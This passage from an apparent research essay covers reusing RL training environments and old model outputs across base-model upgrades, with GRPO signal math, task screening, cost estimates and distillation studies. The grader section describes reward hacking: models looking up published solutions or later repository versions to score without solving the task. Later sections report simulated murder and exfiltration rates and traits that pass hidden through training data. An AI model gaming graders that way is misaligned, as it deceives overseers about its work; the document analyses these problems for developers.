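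In one of Zhang's examples, the state is a Linux system with a web service that won't start. The task is to get it running, the tools are shell commands, and the grader is a test that checks whether the service responds. In another, an agent handles a customer's return under a written policy. The grader compares the order database with the correct final state and checks that the agent followed the policy and gave the customer the right information.

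In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues describe environments as separate software packages, each with a set of tasks, a procedure for running an attempt and functions that score it. None of these parts depends on the weights or vocabulary of the model in training. The procedure exchanges text with the model through a standard interface, so changing the model means connecting to a different server. They checked their web research environment by training Qwen3-4B in it, though they built it for a 106-billion-parameter model whose base came from a different developer than Qwen3-4B's.

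The scaffold is the part most likely to need work. For their software tasks, Senghaas and colleagues replaced one tool because the model filled in a field that served no purpose. They also rewrote a scaffold's prompt and changed the command format it expected. These are small changes compared with building the 20,000 prepared code repositories that the same environments use.

### When a task provides a training signal

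GRPO, the widely used algorithm mentioned earlier, runs a group of attempts at one task and compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

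Let p be the model's pass rate on a task and G the number of attempts in a group. If the attempts are independent, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group contains both passes and failures, so:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Both Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, and *DRIFT* (2026) derive this formula. The table applies it to four coding tasks with invented pass rates and groups of 16:

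| Task | Old model's pass rate | Chance of a useful group | Successor's pass rate | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing option | 70% | 99.7% | 99% | 15% |
| Fix a failing test | 30% | 99.7% | 95% | 56% |
| Move a module to a new library | 2% | 28% | 30% | 99.7% |
| Rebuild a program from its manual | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2% | 28% |

The missing-option task now gives the successor almost no training signal, while the module-moving task, which gave the old model a signal only occasionally, now gives one reliably. Averaged over the four tasks, the chance of a useful group falls only from 57 to 50 per cent. A pool with a wide range of difficulty can therefore keep much of its value through an upgrade, although different tasks now provide that value. If the developer had kept only the two easier tasks, their average would have dropped from 99.7 to 35 per cent.

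Barber and Denain heard similar advice from people who build and buy environments. One interviewee wanted a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, and another suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent. A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, so one founder would accept such a task only after a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

One interviewee would discard a task at a pass rate of around 70 per cent, although a group of 16 is still almost certain to be useful at that rate. Explaining this requires an estimate of how much the model gains from a useful group, which the formula does not give. Li and colleagues estimate that an update raises the pass rate by an amount roughly proportional to p(1 − p)². This gain peaks at a pass rate of one third, and falls to 43 per cent of the peak at a pass rate of 70 per cent and under 2 per cent of it at 95 per cent.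 Zhang uses the variance of the score, p(1 − p), which peaks at one half. Both are approximations, but under either one a task loses most of its value well before the model passes it every time.

A model can also exhaust a pool of problems within one training run. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. At first the model failed all eight attempts on nearly every problem. The share of useful problems, those with both passes and failures, then rose but stayed below 60 per cent. By 1,000 iterations it had fallen to about 20 per cent because the model now passed many problems every time. A successor that began with those pass rates would waste about four fifths of its attempts from the first step.

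More attempts can make some tasks useful for training. For a task with pass rate p, it takes an average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 attempts to get both a pass and a failure, or 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 100 at 1 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore took attempts away from easy problems and gave the hardest up to 93. This raised the useful share by 20 to 40 per cent and average test scores by 2 to 4 points. Reaching the same scores without this change would have taken about twice the computing. A task with a 99 per cent pass rate also needs about 100 attempts, but the model has almost nothing left to gain from it.

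### Screening old tasks for a new model

Several reports from 2026 show how few of the tasks in an existing pool suit a particular model. *LEGO-RL* (2026) started with 36,884 candidate coding tasks, of which 21,681 passed checks that the task ran and its grader worked. Qwen3.6-27B then tried each of these four times, and the developers kept the 2,699 tasks (12 per cent) that it solved one, two or three times. *LEGO-RL* compared pools of equal size and found that this screening mattered because it kept enough tasks with a usable signal in the training mix.

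*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar figures for Qwen3.5-27B, which made eight attempts at each task:

| Tasks | Number | Failed every time | Passed sometimes | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, stage 1 | 4,886 | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| Software engineering, stage 2 | 3,020 | 51% | 14% | 34% |
| CodeWorld, stage 2 | 3,122 | 82% | 15% | 2% |

(The remaining tasks did not run properly.)

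*Maco-RL* dropped mastered tasks from a set of command-line environments, to avoid repeated training on what the model could already do, but kept every working task in the two groups above. Keeping the tasks the model failed is easy to justify. It is less clear why *Maco-RL* kept the 1,034 mastered tasks from stage 2, though they may help prevent the model from losing old skills.

Screening tasks with only a few attempts can also reject tasks that the model sometimes solves. If a model's true pass rate on a task is 20 per cent, it will fail all of four attempts 41 per cent of the time, and all of eight attempts 17 per cent of the time. Some of the tasks that *LEGO-RL* rejected would therefore have been useful straight away.

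The list of 21,681 working tasks is the one to keep for reuse, because the shorter list suits only one model with one scaffold. Repeating the screen would take about 87,000 attempts, which is modest by current standards. The start-up Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for its first open model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

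Old environments may also have unnoticed faults. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reused another team's pool of 14,399 command-line environments. It first removed flawed environments, using written criteria and GPT-5.4 as a judge, and then removed those that a capable agent could not solve. About 3,500 (24 per cent) remained. Tasks removed only because they were too hard should go back into the pool at the next upgrade, but flawed tasks are useless to every later model until someone repairs them.

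### Shared environments on another developer's base model

INTELLECT-3 is a well-documented case of environments being used to train another developer's base model. Prime Intellect, which runs a public library of environments, used some of them to post-train the GLM-4.5-Air base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. These environments included 21,200 mathematics problems, 29,300 science problems, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming problems, as well as tasks in web research and software repair. Much of this material came from earlier public datasets, so some of it was being used for the second or third time.

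Senghaas and colleagues estimated difficulty by having small Qwen3-4B models try most of the problems 8 or 16 times, then removed the easy ones. This takes little compute, and a problem that a 4B model always solves is probably too easy for a 106B one. The estimate is less informative for hard problems, because one that the small model never solves may be easy, useful or impossible for the large model. The team therefore sorted problems again during training by the large model's results, and stopped using any problem that it solved in all 16 attempts.

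Z.ai had post-trained the same base model itself, which gives an unusually direct comparison:

| Test | Z.ai's post-training (GLM-4.5-Air) | Prime Intellect's (INTELLECT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.9 | 81.9 |

The shared environments account for only part of this result. Before reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about six million examples, many with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. During reinforcement learning, the AIME 2025 score rose from roughly 85 to 88 and the LiveCodeBench score from roughly 66 to 72. The model had therefore probably overtaken Z.ai's version on both tests before reinforcement learning began. None of the six tests covers web research or software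 repair, so they don't show whether the environments for those tasks carried over well.

Scores were still rising when the run ended, which suggests that the model could still learn more from the pool. The recovered share is impossible to calculate because Senghaas and colleagues did not report scores for the base model or build new environments for comparison. They did show that a team can use public environments and a base model from elsewhere to produce a competitive reasoning model in about two months on 512 GPUs.

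### What reuse saves

Some tasks and environments cost far more than the usual $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a complex software engineering task occasionally costs $20,000. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, though one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Two founders separately said customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

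*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives Mechanize's estimate of the computing cost per task. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run. It also assumes that a developer uses each task in five runs, counting both research and production, which brings the cost over the task's lifetime to $2,400.

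The earlier comparison, in which reuse saves 8 to 45 per cent of the combined cost, therefore assumes that the developer repeats all five runs. If the new base model needs only one run, reuse saves 29 to 81 per cent. Most upgrades probably need more than one run but fewer than five, since developers usually experiment before the final run.

Mechanize sells environments, and Erdil and colleagues use the estimate to argue that laboratories should pay more for each task, an argument that a high computing cost supports. The estimate also uses the price per token that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which includes any profit margin. They defend this price as an opportunity cost, because a developer could have sold the same computing to customers.

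Published training runs suggest that attempts cost much less with smaller models. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or around 7 million GPU hours for 100 million attempts, which is about 4 GPU minutes per attempt. INTELLECT-3 used 480 GPUs for about 25 minutes to process 4,096 attempts, or about 3 GPU minutes each. Even at an assumed $10 per GPU hour, an attempt would cost 50 to 70 cents, while Erdil and colleagues' figures imply $7.50. At Beam's rate, 64 attempts would cost about $45, and a developer who already had the task would save 82 to 98 per cent. Beam and INTELLECT-3 activate only 23 and 12 billion parameters per token, respectively, so attempts by a frontier model would probably cost more, especially on tasks that take hours.

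Total spending, however, suggests that free environments would not reduce a frontier laboratory's budget by much. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different companies and the computing covers far more than reinforcement learning. Demand is growing, though. A manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz (2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*) that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

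For a large laboratory, the main benefit of reusing environments may be the time it saves. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it very hard to produce more tasks without a drop in quality, because someone has to check the tasks and manage the experts who write them. A stock of tested tasks lets a developer start training a new base model while that work continues.

Vendors also treat environments as goods that lose value. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that they have an incentive to sell each product to as many customers as possible before models become too capable to learn from it. It estimates that American companies sell about $500 million worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including environments, and cites reports that these laboratories buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. Such purchases make sense for a laboratory with a weaker model, because a task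 that the leading model passes 99 per cent of the time may still be useful for training a model that is a year behind.

### Repairing the grader

A rising pass rate can also mean that the model has learned to reward hack, which is to get a high score without doing the task. In a coding environment, for example, it may search for a published solution or look for the fix in later versions of the repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

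A grader that was good enough for the old base model may have a weakness that only a more capable model can exploit, so a developer needs to read a sample of the attempts that passed after every upgrade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model passes an old task 97 per cent of the time but really solves it in only 60 per cent of attempts. With the old grader, a group of 16 attempts is useful 39 per cent of the time, and training may reward cheating. A corrected grader would lower the pass rate to 60 per cent and make almost every group useful. The task can still be used for training, and fixing its grader may cost much less than buying another task.

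Graders can also be too strict. Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based mathematics checker rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they had a small language model recheck every answer marked wrong. In *LEGO-RL*, about 2.5 per cent of the inspected tasks had graders that applied the reference solution incorrectly. Such an error makes a task look impossible, and the developer may keep the task for a future model that will fail it too.

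A finer grading scale can make tasks that a model always passes useful for training again. The formula for useful groups assumes that an attempt either passes or fails. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many programs pass the same tests, although some are better designed. If the grader also scores design, 16 working programs can receive different scores, and the model can learn from them. But judging design usually takes another language model, which is easier to fool than a test. Zhang reports that one such grader, a learned model that reads the agent's record of its work, responded to the style of the reasoning instead of the quality of the code.

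Some environments are faulty because of what their tasks leave out. In *LegoEnv* (2026), every request required the agent to change something, so no task rewarded it for declining. After supervised training on attempts at these tasks, two models became 5 to 8 points worse at recognising requests that none of their tools could meet. A developer who reuses such environments passes the same gap on to each new model.

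### Making new tasks from old environments

When a model has mastered a task, the developer can often change the task and keep the rest of the environment. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) automates this. It measures the current model's pass rate on each existing task and selects some to make harder, easier or just different. Since the new pass rates aren't known in advance, the selection assumes that a harder version lowers the pass rate by up to 25 points and an easier one raises it by up to 25. A language model then rewrites the instructions, files and grader together, and the new task enters training only if a reference solution passes.

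Another method is to join tasks together. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) starts from 300 small reasoning environments, each of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes more than 95 per cent of the time, and uses the output of one as the input to another. This can make a mastered skill useful for training again. If a model passes each step 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it completes a chain of ten steps 60 per cent of the time. With 16 attempts, the chance of a useful group, one with both passes and failures, rises from 56 per cent for one step to more than 99.9 per cent for the chain. The model would then be learning to stay reliable over a long task, which is a different skill from any of the steps.

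Software can supply new tasks almost indefinitely. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method that takes a working code repository, introduces errors and checks that at least one test now fails. It can also combine several small errors into a harder task that involves more than one file. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose having models recreate whole programs from a detailed description and checking the results against the originals. Tasks could range from simple command-line tools to games and professional software. They concede that good tests would still take considerable work and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly.

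However, training on more tasks does not always make a model more capable. *LegoEnv* trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 1,516 environments. By step 40, the model's pass rate on a separate test had risen from 37.6 per cent to between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant gain. The pass rate then stopped rising, while the model's score on the training environments kept improving. By the formula, the training groups were still useful, but the model was learning things that helped only in those environments. Zhang likewise reports diminishing returns in two projects that added more environments of the same general kind.

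Pass rates alone can't show whether training on an old environment still improves performance on other tasks. A developer should therefore also test for this transfer, by training on the environment briefly and measuring the effect on tasks from elsewhere. If the transfer has gone, harder versions of the same tasks may not restore it, and the money is better spent on a new domain.

### Benchmarks and training examples

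Tasks that no longer suit reinforcement learning can still be used as tests. Senghaas and colleagues use the same code for training and evaluation, so switching a task from one to the other takes little work. A mastered task can show that an upgrade has broken something that used to work, though it can't distinguish between two strong models. The result is trustworthy only if the developer has kept the task, and the old model's solutions to it, out of the new model's training data. Demand for this use is small. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times more often than for benchmarks.

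Environments can also produce examples for SFT, which needs only one good attempt per task and no variation in scores. The best source is the tasks that the old model solves on almost every attempt. Some labs also add old attempts to midtraining, but the environment then stops being useful for RL sooner, because a base model that has already seen successful attempts will probably start with a higher pass rate on the same tasks.

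## Training the new model on the old model's outputs

Reinforcement learning is expensive largely because the model has to search for approaches that work. A developer can store the model's correct solutions, which show the approaches it found, and train the next model to imitate them, so that ordinary SFT replaces part of the new model's reinforcement learning.

### From solved problems to training examples

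The developer has the old model attempt each problem in a set several times and keeps the reasoning traces that a grader accepts, a method called rejection sampling. The developer then uses these traces as SFT examples for the new model or adds them to its midtraining mix.

Discarding failed attempts makes the data more reliable than the model that generated it. If the old model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts, 16 attempts have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one correct solution, and the new model trains only on correct ones. But if the pass rate is 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to 1.6 per cent. Stored traces therefore cover very little beyond the problems that the old model could solve at least occasionally.

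The developer also has to choose between imitation, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and more reinforcement learning. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that SFT is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. A founder added that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to set up.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

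The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave an early demonstration in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of one model, all built on the DeepSeek-V3 base. A round of reinforcement learning produced a version called Dev2, which attempted a large set of problems several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct solutions, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, some of them from the SFT data of the earlier DeepSeek-V3 chat model.

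The finished set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU hours. By comparison, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that was trained without SFT, took 101,000 GPU hours.

Guo and colleagues first used the set to train their own base model again from the start. The base had scored 15.6 per cent on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning, and Dev2 had reached 74.0 per cent. The retrained version, Dev3, scored 78.1 per cent after imitation alone. Imitation therefore recovered the whole gain on this test, but the conditions were easy because the teacher and the student came from the same base.

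They then fine-tuned six models from other developers on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with traces | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with traces | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with traces | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with traces | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
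| Qwen2.5-32B, with traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with traces | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Dev2, which wrote the reasoning traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |

The two rows for Qwen2.5-32B compare training on the stored examples with repeating the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, over five million in total, but produced a much weaker model than two or three passes over the stored examples did. On AIME 2024, the recovered share is at least 154 per cent, whatever the untrained model scored.

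That figure makes reuse look more effective than it would usually be in an upgrade, because the teacher had 671 billion parameters and the student 32 billion. In an upgrade, the old model is the teacher and is usually the weaker model. The experiment does show that written traces can transfer between model families and tokenizers, whereas weight differences need elaborate alignment to do so.

Imitation also worked where reinforcement learning had given poor results. Guo and colleagues' early reinforcement learning runs on a 7B and a 16B model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 per cent, while the slightly newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 55.5 per cent after training on traces.

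The developers of Olmo 3 and INTELLECT-3 later used traces from the same teacher.

### Letting the new model write

Stored traces are off-policy. If the new model makes a mistake early in a solution, it reaches a point that none of the traces cover, so it hasn't been trained to continue from there. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on imitation when combining the skills of several teachers.

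In on-policy distillation, the new model writes the response and the old model scores it. For each token, the developer compares the probability that the old model gives it with the probability that the new model gave it:

signal = log(old model's probability) − log(new model's probability)

Suppose the new model writes a token that it gave a 50 per cent chance. If the old model gives that token 5 per cent, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the new model less likely to write it there. If the old model gives it 90 per cent, the signal is +0.6, and training makes the token more likely.

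A grader usually gives a whole attempt one score, but this method scores every token, so a 5,000-token solution provides 5,000 signals. It also needs only one attempt per problem, whereas GRPO compares several. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training on batches of 512 responses, one per prompt, with the graders switched off. The training used only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. A developer can instead compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which gives a fuller signal but requires handling far more numbers.

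The old model must remain available throughout this training. With stored traces, the developer can delete the old model once it has written them.

### Specialists as teachers

Many recent reports describe using this method to combine specialists. The developer trains separate models in areas such as mathematics, code and search, then distils them into a single model. *Motif 3* used seven specialists and *Solar Open 2* used twelve. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, and MiMo-V2-Flash's training could combine the teachers' scores with rewards from graders.

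Adding teachers requires more memory but little extra computation, because each response goes to only one teacher. *Solar Open 2*'s twelve teachers had 250 billion parameters each and could not all fit on the GPUs, so its developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded each one when needed.

Distillation can preserve nearly all of what the specialists learned. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that one student recovered 97.0 per cent of the average gain of six specialists that work with images and text, while the best earlier method recovered 79.8 per cent. On a separate set of five specialists, the figures were 97.5 and 94.1 per cent. The method first merges the specialists' weights, then concentrates on problems that a specialist solves and the student fails.

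The specialists in *Branch and Consolidate* all started from the student they later taught, which makes distillation easier than in an upgrade to a new base model. The five specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also share one base checkpoint, which gives them the common vocabulary that token-by-token distillation needs. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar point about its four teachers and adds that a shared chat template reduces mismatch. A developer who trains new specialists from each new base repeats the reinforcement learning and saves only the effort of designing the method.

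An old specialist can score a new model's tokens if the vocabulary hasn't changed. *Proxy OPD* shows that the idea can work between generations by carrying a training signal from a Qwen2.5 mathematics model to Qwen3-8B. But when the vocabulary changes, as it did between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the two models divide the same text at different points, so their probabilities no longer correspond token by token. Stored traces are then much simpler to use, because the new tokenizer can split their text again.

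Training only to match the old model's probabilities also makes the new model worse wherever it was already the better of the two. The selection used in *Branch and Consolidate* suggests using the old model as a teacher only on problems that it solves and the new one doesn't. Mixing in rewards from graders also helps, because training can then favor high-scoring outputs that the old model considers unlikely.

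### When the traces do not suit the student

Good traces can still be poor training data for a particular model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, exploratory traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a separate comparison, the solutions came from either a 72B or a 3B Qwen model. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

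| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and larger models did better with long ones. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, since the 3B student did about equally well with either teacher and only the smallest students did better with the small teacher.

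Li and colleagues suggest that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a strong model's reasoning. They found a smaller gap in a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics, which supports this. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's traces worked on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though DeepSeek also used about a hundred times as many examples. Li and colleagues also found a larger gap in base models than in instruction-tuned ones, which matters because an upgrade starts from a base model.

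Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, better than when trained on either kind alone. A developer with a stock of long traces could therefore still use some of them to train a small model.

Larger models have a different difficulty, which comes from the style of the reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied training that was meant to make Qwen3-32B behave more safely. It used about 10,000 responses in which Anthropic's Claude Opus reasons from a philosophy of impermanence. They measured safety as the rate of murder and exfiltration in simulated scenarios, and general ability with GPQA Diamond:

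| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Rate of murder and exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2–3% |
| Responses with the same philosophy, written by Qwen | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses, mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses first, Qwen's ordinary answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

(De la Fuente and Conmy did not evaluate all of these models together, so small differences mean little.)

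Training on Claude's responses instilled the behaviour but lowered the model's GPQA score by 22 points. Part of the drop came from questions the trained model never finished. In a similar run that updated all the weights, the trained model gave a final answer to about 71 per cent of questions, compared with 98 per cent for the original. It was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

Adding about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts restored nearly all the lost ability. When Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts instead, the trained model scored only 39 per cent on GPQA. The recovery therefore depended on which model wrote the answers, not just on the extra general training.

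A predecessor may be a safer teacher than another company's model. In a smaller experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy had different models rewrite training responses for Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 73 to 74 per cent on GPQA before training. Its score fell to between 57 and 60 per cent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 68 or 69 per cent with rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a close relative. Training on its own rewrites led to about the same drop as training on Qwen3.6-27B's. The loss was greater when the student assigned the text a lower probability. A developer can measure this probability for the old model's outputs before training the new model on them.

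The damage did not appear on every test, as the source of the responses made no clear difference on MMLU, which measures general knowledge. DeepSeek's traces also came from an unrelated model, yet they greatly raised Qwen's and Llama's scores. DeepSeek's traces were verified solutions to the same kinds of problem as the tests, while the Claude responses had nothing to do with GPQA. Training on an unrelated model's traces can apparently improve the skill they contain while damaging others. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account, since Gemma's programming score collapsed after SFT on Qwen's mathematics solutions.

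### Passing the teacher

Imitation normally leaves the student near its teacher's level, but reinforcement learning can take it further because the grader doesn't depend on the teacher. DeepSeek's own versions show both stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev2, the teacher | Dev3, after imitation | R1, after more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
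| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1444 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

Before reinforcement learning, Dev3 scored slightly higher than Dev2 on all five tests. Removing Dev2's wrong answers from the training data probably helped, though Dev3 also trained on new kinds of data. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, then added almost 300 points to the Codeforces rating but raised the GPQA score very little.

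The table also shows how a weakness can pass from teacher to student. R1-Zero scored clearly higher than Dev2 on GPQA and the mathematics olympiad. Dev3 learned from Dev2, and neither Dev3 nor the finished R1 regained R1-Zero's scores. The developer's choice of which version writes the traces therefore affects which earlier gains the successor is likely to miss.

For the new model to surpass the teacher through reinforcement learning, it needs problems of suitable difficulty, including some that the teacher rarely solved, and it needs to keep trying different approaches. Kang and colleagues found that repeated passes over SFT data can lower the score after reinforcement learning, so imitating for too long is a risk. DeepSeek trained its six smaller students by imitation alone. Guo and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning would have improved these students substantially, but left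 that work to other researchers.

### OpenAI's goblins

Old outputs also carry habits that nobody intended to keep. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company noticed in November that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem alarming, and a single mention in an answer did no harm.

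The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

The instructions were only part of the reason the model mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned either creature with responses to the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

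OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common under those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common, the model's responses became SFT data, and training on that data made the words more common again. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

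OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the creatures unless one is clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording.

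OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 has a new base model, so it isn't publicly known whether this fault carried over to one. If GPT-5.5 continued from older weights, it could have inherited the habit through them. If it has a new base, the old responses in its SFT data are a more likely source. GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning may also have included the faulty reward, since OpenAI found the cause only after training had begun. A comparison with a GPT-5.5 trained without the creature examples would show how much the data contributed, but OpenAI has not published one.

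### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Searching the data for the word "goblin" could reveal the source of the goblin habit, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data contain no visible sign of the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenter tells a teacher model to love cats, for example, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and filters out everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal more often.

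Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) summarises why: a training step towards the teacher's outputs is then also a step towards its trait. If the starting weights differ, there is no reason for training on the same numbers to change the student's view of cats. The effect should therefore matter mainly when a successor continues from the old weights, and much less when the developer pretrains a new base from scratch.

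Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with shared weights. With the LoRA adapter size that produced the strongest effect, a trained Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9 per cent. When they removed the system prompt used in training, this fell to 12.9 per cent. The effect weakened with larger adapters and disappeared when training updated all the weights. They conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA.

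*Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes this conclusion. It reports a more reliable version of the transfer that doesn't require LoRA and can even pass on particular phrases. Large developers who post-train a new model can afford to update all its weights, which offers considerable protection if Nief and colleagues are right, but not if the effect can occur without LoRA.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

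A filter can remove faults that the developer knows about and can recognise in the text. DeepSeek discarded outputs that had wrong answers or mixed languages, and OpenAI could search for creature words. Even these filters can remove too much, so they need care. A rule against every animal would also have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. If the developer leaves the faulty reward in place, new examples of the same habit will soon appear.

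Faults that nobody has noticed are harder to remove. Each mention of a goblin was harmless by itself, and OpenAI noticed the pattern only when it counted words across many responses. Comparing word frequencies in the old model's outputs with those in ordinary text might have revealed it earlier. But this comparison would not reveal a tendency that the model expresses in different words each time, or faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

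Some unwanted traits pass between unrelated models despite attempts to detect them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset that taught concise answers also passed on biases across model families. None of their defences could reliably find the biases in the data. Switching to a new base model therefore blocks transfer that needs shared weights, but some traits can still get past a filter and reach the new model.

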